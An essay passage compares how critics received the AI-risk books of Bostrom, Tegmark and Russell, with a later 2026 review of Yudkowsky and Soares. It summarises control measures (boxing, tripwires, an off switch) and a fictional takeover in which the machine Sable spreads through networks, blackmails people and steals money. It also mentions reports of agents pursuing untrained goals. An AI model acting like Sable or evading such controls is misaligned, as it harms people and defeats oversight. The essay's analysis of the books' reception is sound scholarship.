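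Rosengrün also found Bostrom's defence of posthumans, the enhanced beings that people might become, circular. Bostrom argues for a concept of dignity broad enough to cover posthumans, then uses it to show that they have dignity. Rosengrün also did not believe that people could freely choose whether to enhance themselves. He wrote that he could refuse to use the internet, but then he could hardly work as a philosopher of technology. Similarly, his students might come to prefer lecturers with enhanced minds.

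Even so, Rosengrün recommended the essays and said that one simply has to have read Bostrom. He also agreed that scholars had neglected human extinction while giving far more attention to trivia such as dung beetles and *Star Trek*. So a hostile reviewer still accepted that the risk deserves priority. He was angry about Bostrom's hopes for posthumans, and the warning in *Superintelligenz* does not depend on them.

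One of Rosengrün's complaints concerned the translation. Bostrom wrote that the discovery of the atomic bomb could have ended civilisation if nuclear weapons had not needed a rare and expensive ingredient. In the German version, the need for this ingredient luckily saved us from the atomic bomb itself, which sounds horribly cynical after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rosengrün cleared Bostrom after checking the English original, but a reviewer with less time might have blamed him.

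### What happens when the same magazine reviews all three?

*Physik Journal* offers the fairest comparison available because it covered all three books in one issue, for the same readers and four years after AlphaGo's victory at Go. Eberl wrote about Bostrom's and Tegmark's books, and Marco Huber wrote about the English edition of *Human Compatible*. Neither disputed a premise, a step in the argument, the priority of the risk or an author's standing.

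Bostrom got the strongest endorsement of the three. Eberl reported that Tegmark thinks it unimportant whether machines overtake the human brain in 30 years or 300, and remarked that hardly any of Tegmark's scenarios is really pleasant for humanity. He didn't call Tegmark's book an important warning. Huber described Russell's proposal but didn't say whether he thought it would work. In the same set of reviews, Eberl and Huber wrote that no other book combined depth, clarity and breadth as well as Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, but neither praised Russell's warning as highly.

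Each notice is only a paragraph long, and magazines tend to fill such lists with books they want to recommend. The notices still count against the idea that scientifically trained German readers would listen to a physicist or a computer scientist but dismiss a philosopher.

The table covers the complete German-language texts known for each book. It leaves out Thorn's review, which is in English, and Rosengrün's, which is about other essays. It also leaves out the bookseller's twelve press quotations for *Human Compatible*.

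| | *Superintelligenz* | *Leben 3.0* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete texts found | 1 short notice | 1 short notice | 1 short notice, 1 full review |
| Dispute the premise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispute a step in the argument | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dispute the priority of the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispute the author's standing or motives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only objection comes from Kolossa, whose 2022 review doubted Russell's remedy rather than his warning. This doesn't show that the computer scientist met the most resistance, because he is also the only author in the table with a full review, which has room for objections.

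### How many reviews would a fair comparison need?

The zeros in the table are almost no evidence, because even if half of all German-language reviewers had dismissed Bostrom's premise, one review picked at random would still have a 50 per cent chance of containing no dismissal.

Even a larger collection could mislead. Suppose four of eight reviews dismissed the premise of one book and none of three dismissed the premise of another. That difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 11 reviews contain no dismissal, and of the 165 ways to choose three reviews for the second book, 35 use only those seven. If the dismissals fell at random, the second book would therefore receive none with a probability of 35/165, or about 21 per cent.

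The problem gets worse when a researcher looks for four kinds of objection at once. If each kind appeared in four of the 11 reviews, independently of the others, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that at least one kind was missing from all the second book's reviews, so a researcher looking for a contrast in that book's favour would probably find one.

More reviews would quickly make the comparison more informative. If eight of 16 reviews of the first book were dismissive and none of six reviews of the second were, the probability of such a split arising by chance would fall to about 4 per cent. That calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently. Reviewers who copy the same blurb or read one another provide less information than the same number of independent reviewers.

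When a paper doesn't review a book, that is resistance only if the editor found the subject absurd. The editor may instead have received no copy, have just covered a similar book, or have seen nothing to argue about. The number of hostile reviews also depends on how many critics reviewed the book. If half of all critics would dismiss either of two books, one with 12 reviews would get six dismissals on average, and one with two reviews would get one.

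### Did critics object to the authors' professions?

If Bostrom met resistance because he was a philosopher, we would expect critics to have complained about his profession and given Tegmark and Russell more credit. The English-language reviews contain little evidence of this.

A reviewer of *Superintelligence* (2014) on a blog about popular science books counts Bostrom's profession in his favour. The reviewer opens by complaining about physicists such as Stephen Hawking who had declared philosophy dead, and challenges them to read Bostrom and still call philosophy pointless. The science editor of the *Financial Times* thought the language was sometimes opaque in a way that betrayed a philosophy professor, but found the case for starting work on the problem convincing. Like Eberl, these reviewers thought the book demanding, but a difficult style can put some readers off without making the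 rest disagree.

Critics who did attack Bostrom's standing objected to his politics of human enhancement. *Toward Dystopia*, a review in the American religious magazine First Things, introduces him as a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association who has tried to give the movement a serious academic air. Transhumanists want to improve and extend human life through technology, and the reviewer traces their ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics. Rosengrün's complaint is close to this one, though it appeared in a very different kind of publication. Such critics have much less to attack in *Human Compatible*, because Russell wants to keep people in control and does not propose to improve them.

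Tegmark's training as a physicist did not spare him criticism. Ullstein advertised it as a qualification, but Impett treats it as a reason for suspicion in New Left Review. He observes that popularisers of science are nearly always physicists and usually cosmologists, and groups Tegmark with Carl Sagan, Hawking, Martin Rees and Neil deGrasse Tyson. He thinks they owe their success to reeling off grand fancies, such as black-hole power plants and trips to Alpha Centauri by laser sail. He complains that *Life 3.0* has more detail about the Milky Way than about machine learning, and even less about the role of machine learning in global capitalism.

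Impett also writes that it would be a mistake to think the AI safety movement developed among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories, which might suggest that he would have trusted a computer scientist more. But Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, still received a hostile review of *Human Compatible* in the British journal *Nature*. The reviewer objected to the book's premise and was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive.

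The professional labels are less distinct than they look. Thorn notes that before his doctorate in philosophy, Bostrom had studied physics, mathematics, mathematical logic, computational neuroscience and AI. Suhrkamp mentioned physics first in the author note to its 2014 e-book of Bostrom. In the note to the 2016 special edition, it dropped his studies and began with his chair in philosophy, which made him look more purely a philosopher. Eberl gave Tegmark both labels, calling him an "astrophysicist and philosopher of science".

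### Did the same claims draw the same objections?

A claim seems to meet the same objections whichever author makes it. The three books have much in common, and their authors did not hide it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute advertised *Superintelligence* with praise from both Russell and Tegmark. Russell wrote that Bostrom had charted "the submerged rocks of the future". Tegmark used a line from Russell's London lecture when he asked how people could ensure that superhuman AI, if it became the biggest event in human history, did not also become the last.

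The critic in *Nature* called Russell's definition of intelligence, which rests on achieving objectives, blinkered and thought it led to absurdity. The critic struggled to find any intelligence in Russell's examples, which include a household robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child, a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly, and a machine that suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans.

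Bostrom's paperclip maker and Tegmark's definition are open to the same complaint. The critic has a point about ordinary usage, since nobody would call a cook clever for cooking the family's cat. A more technical version of the objection is that a machine able to outwit people would need to understand them well, and would therefore know that the family wanted its cat alive. But a machine can know what people want without aiming at it, just as a confidence trickster understands a victim's wishes and uses that understanding against the victim.

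Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom, raises a milder form of the same difficulty. The reviewer calls it embarrassing that researchers do not understand what they mean by "intelligence", and says this makes any forecast of human-level machines very uncertain, but accepts that such machines may not be far off. Because of this gap in understanding, one critic rejected Russell's premise, while this reviewer kept an open mind about Bostrom's.

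A related dispute is about whether a mind needs a body. Tegmark claims that computing can run in different materials, and concludes that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett accepts Alan Turing's proof that any universal computer can simulate any other, but denies that Tegmark's conclusion follows from it. A machine that can carry out any computation may still be unable to learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Impett's logic is correct, but it leaves open how much a machine can learn from text, and robots could provide the physical contact.

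Rosengrün makes a similar objection to Bostrom's essay on whether people live in a computer simulation. Bostrom treats it as fairly uncontroversial that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and Rosengrün replies that the whole argument rests on this assumption. Tegmark and Bostrom both treated what a mind is made of as unimportant, and each had a critic who thought he needed a better reason for doing so.

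Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell also make different arguments, and the objections to them differ. The 2014 blog review disputes the intelligence explosion, which Bostrom's and Tegmark's arguments depend on more than Russell's does. It suggests that probably none of the million most intelligent people on earth could design an ultra-powerful computer. This is a useful reminder that computers come from large organisations with factories and inherited knowledge. It is a weaker objection to I. J. Good's original argument, in which the machine would also be better at the work those organisations do.

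The same reviewer asks whether Bostrom has thought enough about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. Thorn, however, found Bostrom convincing on this subject. Bostrom considers "boxing", which means isolating a system physically and cutting it off from information, and "tripwires", which shut it down when it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Thorn agreed that such measures may fail and that engineers should also give the machine a concern for human interests. Russell's book is less open to this objection because the off switch is central to his proposal. But he has to defend a remedy in detail, and Kolossa challenged him on it.

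Bostrom writes in a way that makes the steps of his argument unusually easy to find. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a computer science website at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows labelled theses supporting his central conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Two of these theses are that an early superintelligence could bring any resources on earth under its control and that intelligence does not determine goals. A critic can reject any of the theses by name, which is harder to do with Tegmark's story of the Omega team. Counting objections to particular steps would therefore penalise Bostrom for setting out his steps most clearly.

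### Did publishers and reviewers make the difference?

The evidence here suggests that a publisher influences who reviews a book more than what they think of its argument. A publisher's reputation should still affect the standard that critics apply, and Rosengrün offers one small example. He called it unworthy of a scholarly publisher that Suhrkamp had printed Bostrom's essays without a bibliography, an index or any explanation of why it chose them. Critics are unlikely to say that of an Ullstein paperback. But Rosengrün's main objections were to Bostrom's ethics and premises, and he could have made them against any edition. *Physik Journal* treated books from Suhrkamp, Ullstein and Penguin much the same.

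A reviewer's field is a better guide to what they objected to. Thorn, whose review shows a close interest in theories of evidence, found the gap in Bostrom's account of evidence. Rosengrün, a philosopher of technology, attacked the idea that people can simply decline a technology. Kolossa, who uses cost functions in her daily work, accepted the picture of a machine pursuing an objective, which the critic in *Nature* thought absurd.

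A reviewer's field is much less useful for predicting how severe a review will be. Thorn and Rosengrün are both philosophers in Germany, but one wrote a calm recommendation with one quibble, while the other despaired of Bostrom's arguments. They were reviewing different books, which may fully explain the difference.

### Did AlphaGo change reviewers' minds?

The effect of a writer's profession is hardest to separate from the effect of when the book appeared. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, after the philosopher's book had come out in German but before the other two. If resistance fell after the first book, the later writers' professions or the progress in AI could explain it equally well.

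Reviews of Bostrom written after 2016 can help show whether critics had become more receptive, because they keep the author the same. Eberl's notice fits that idea, but without a German review from 2014 there is nothing to compare it with. Rosengrün, writing in the same year as Eberl, was scathing, though mostly about other subjects.

AlphaGo's victory had limited influence on two English-language critics. Impett explains that it was an advance because AlphaGo first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against itself, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by a formula based on experts' knowledge. Yet Impett still wrote that current applications fell short of human intelligence, and the critic in *Nature* rejected Russell's premise three years after the match. A victory at Go is a good answer to someone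 who thinks machines cannot learn difficult skills, but not to someone who thinks intelligence means something other than winning games.

In autumn 2026, Linß (2026) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the Catholic news agency KNA, under the title *Maschine gegen Mensch* ("Machine against human"). Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, predict that superintelligence will wipe out humanity unless people stop developing more powerful AI. Their claim is far stronger than anything in the three earlier books. Linß acknowledged that it sounds alarmist to many people, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares could explain their fear plausibly.

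Like Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an imaginary machine. Their machine, Sable, develops hidden peculiarities, spreads through company networks after its release, and uses stolen cryptocurrency and blackmail to pay for more computer chips. It finally sets off research into viruses that people have no defence against. Linß found it oppressive how much Sable resembled reality. She mentioned a growing number of reports about AI agents that pursue activities nobody trained them for. Reviewers of *Leben 3.0* could not have read such reports in 2017.

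Her review also suggests that academic titles had become less important. Linß called the authors AI experts, researchers and scientists, although neither is a professor like Tegmark or Russell, and Yudkowsky is self-taught. She questioned the motives of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rather than the authors', suspecting that the companies' part in the debate served their own business interests. She thought that the problem of aligning AI with human aims remained unsolved regardless.

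All this fits the idea that events made the warning easier to accept, but one review is not enough to establish it. Linß also praised Yudkowsky and Soares's explanations of how companies train their models, and a clear explanation might have persuaded her in 2014 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to control AI by agreement, as they have done with nuclear weapons. Linß's main reservation was that this was hardly feasible politically at the time.
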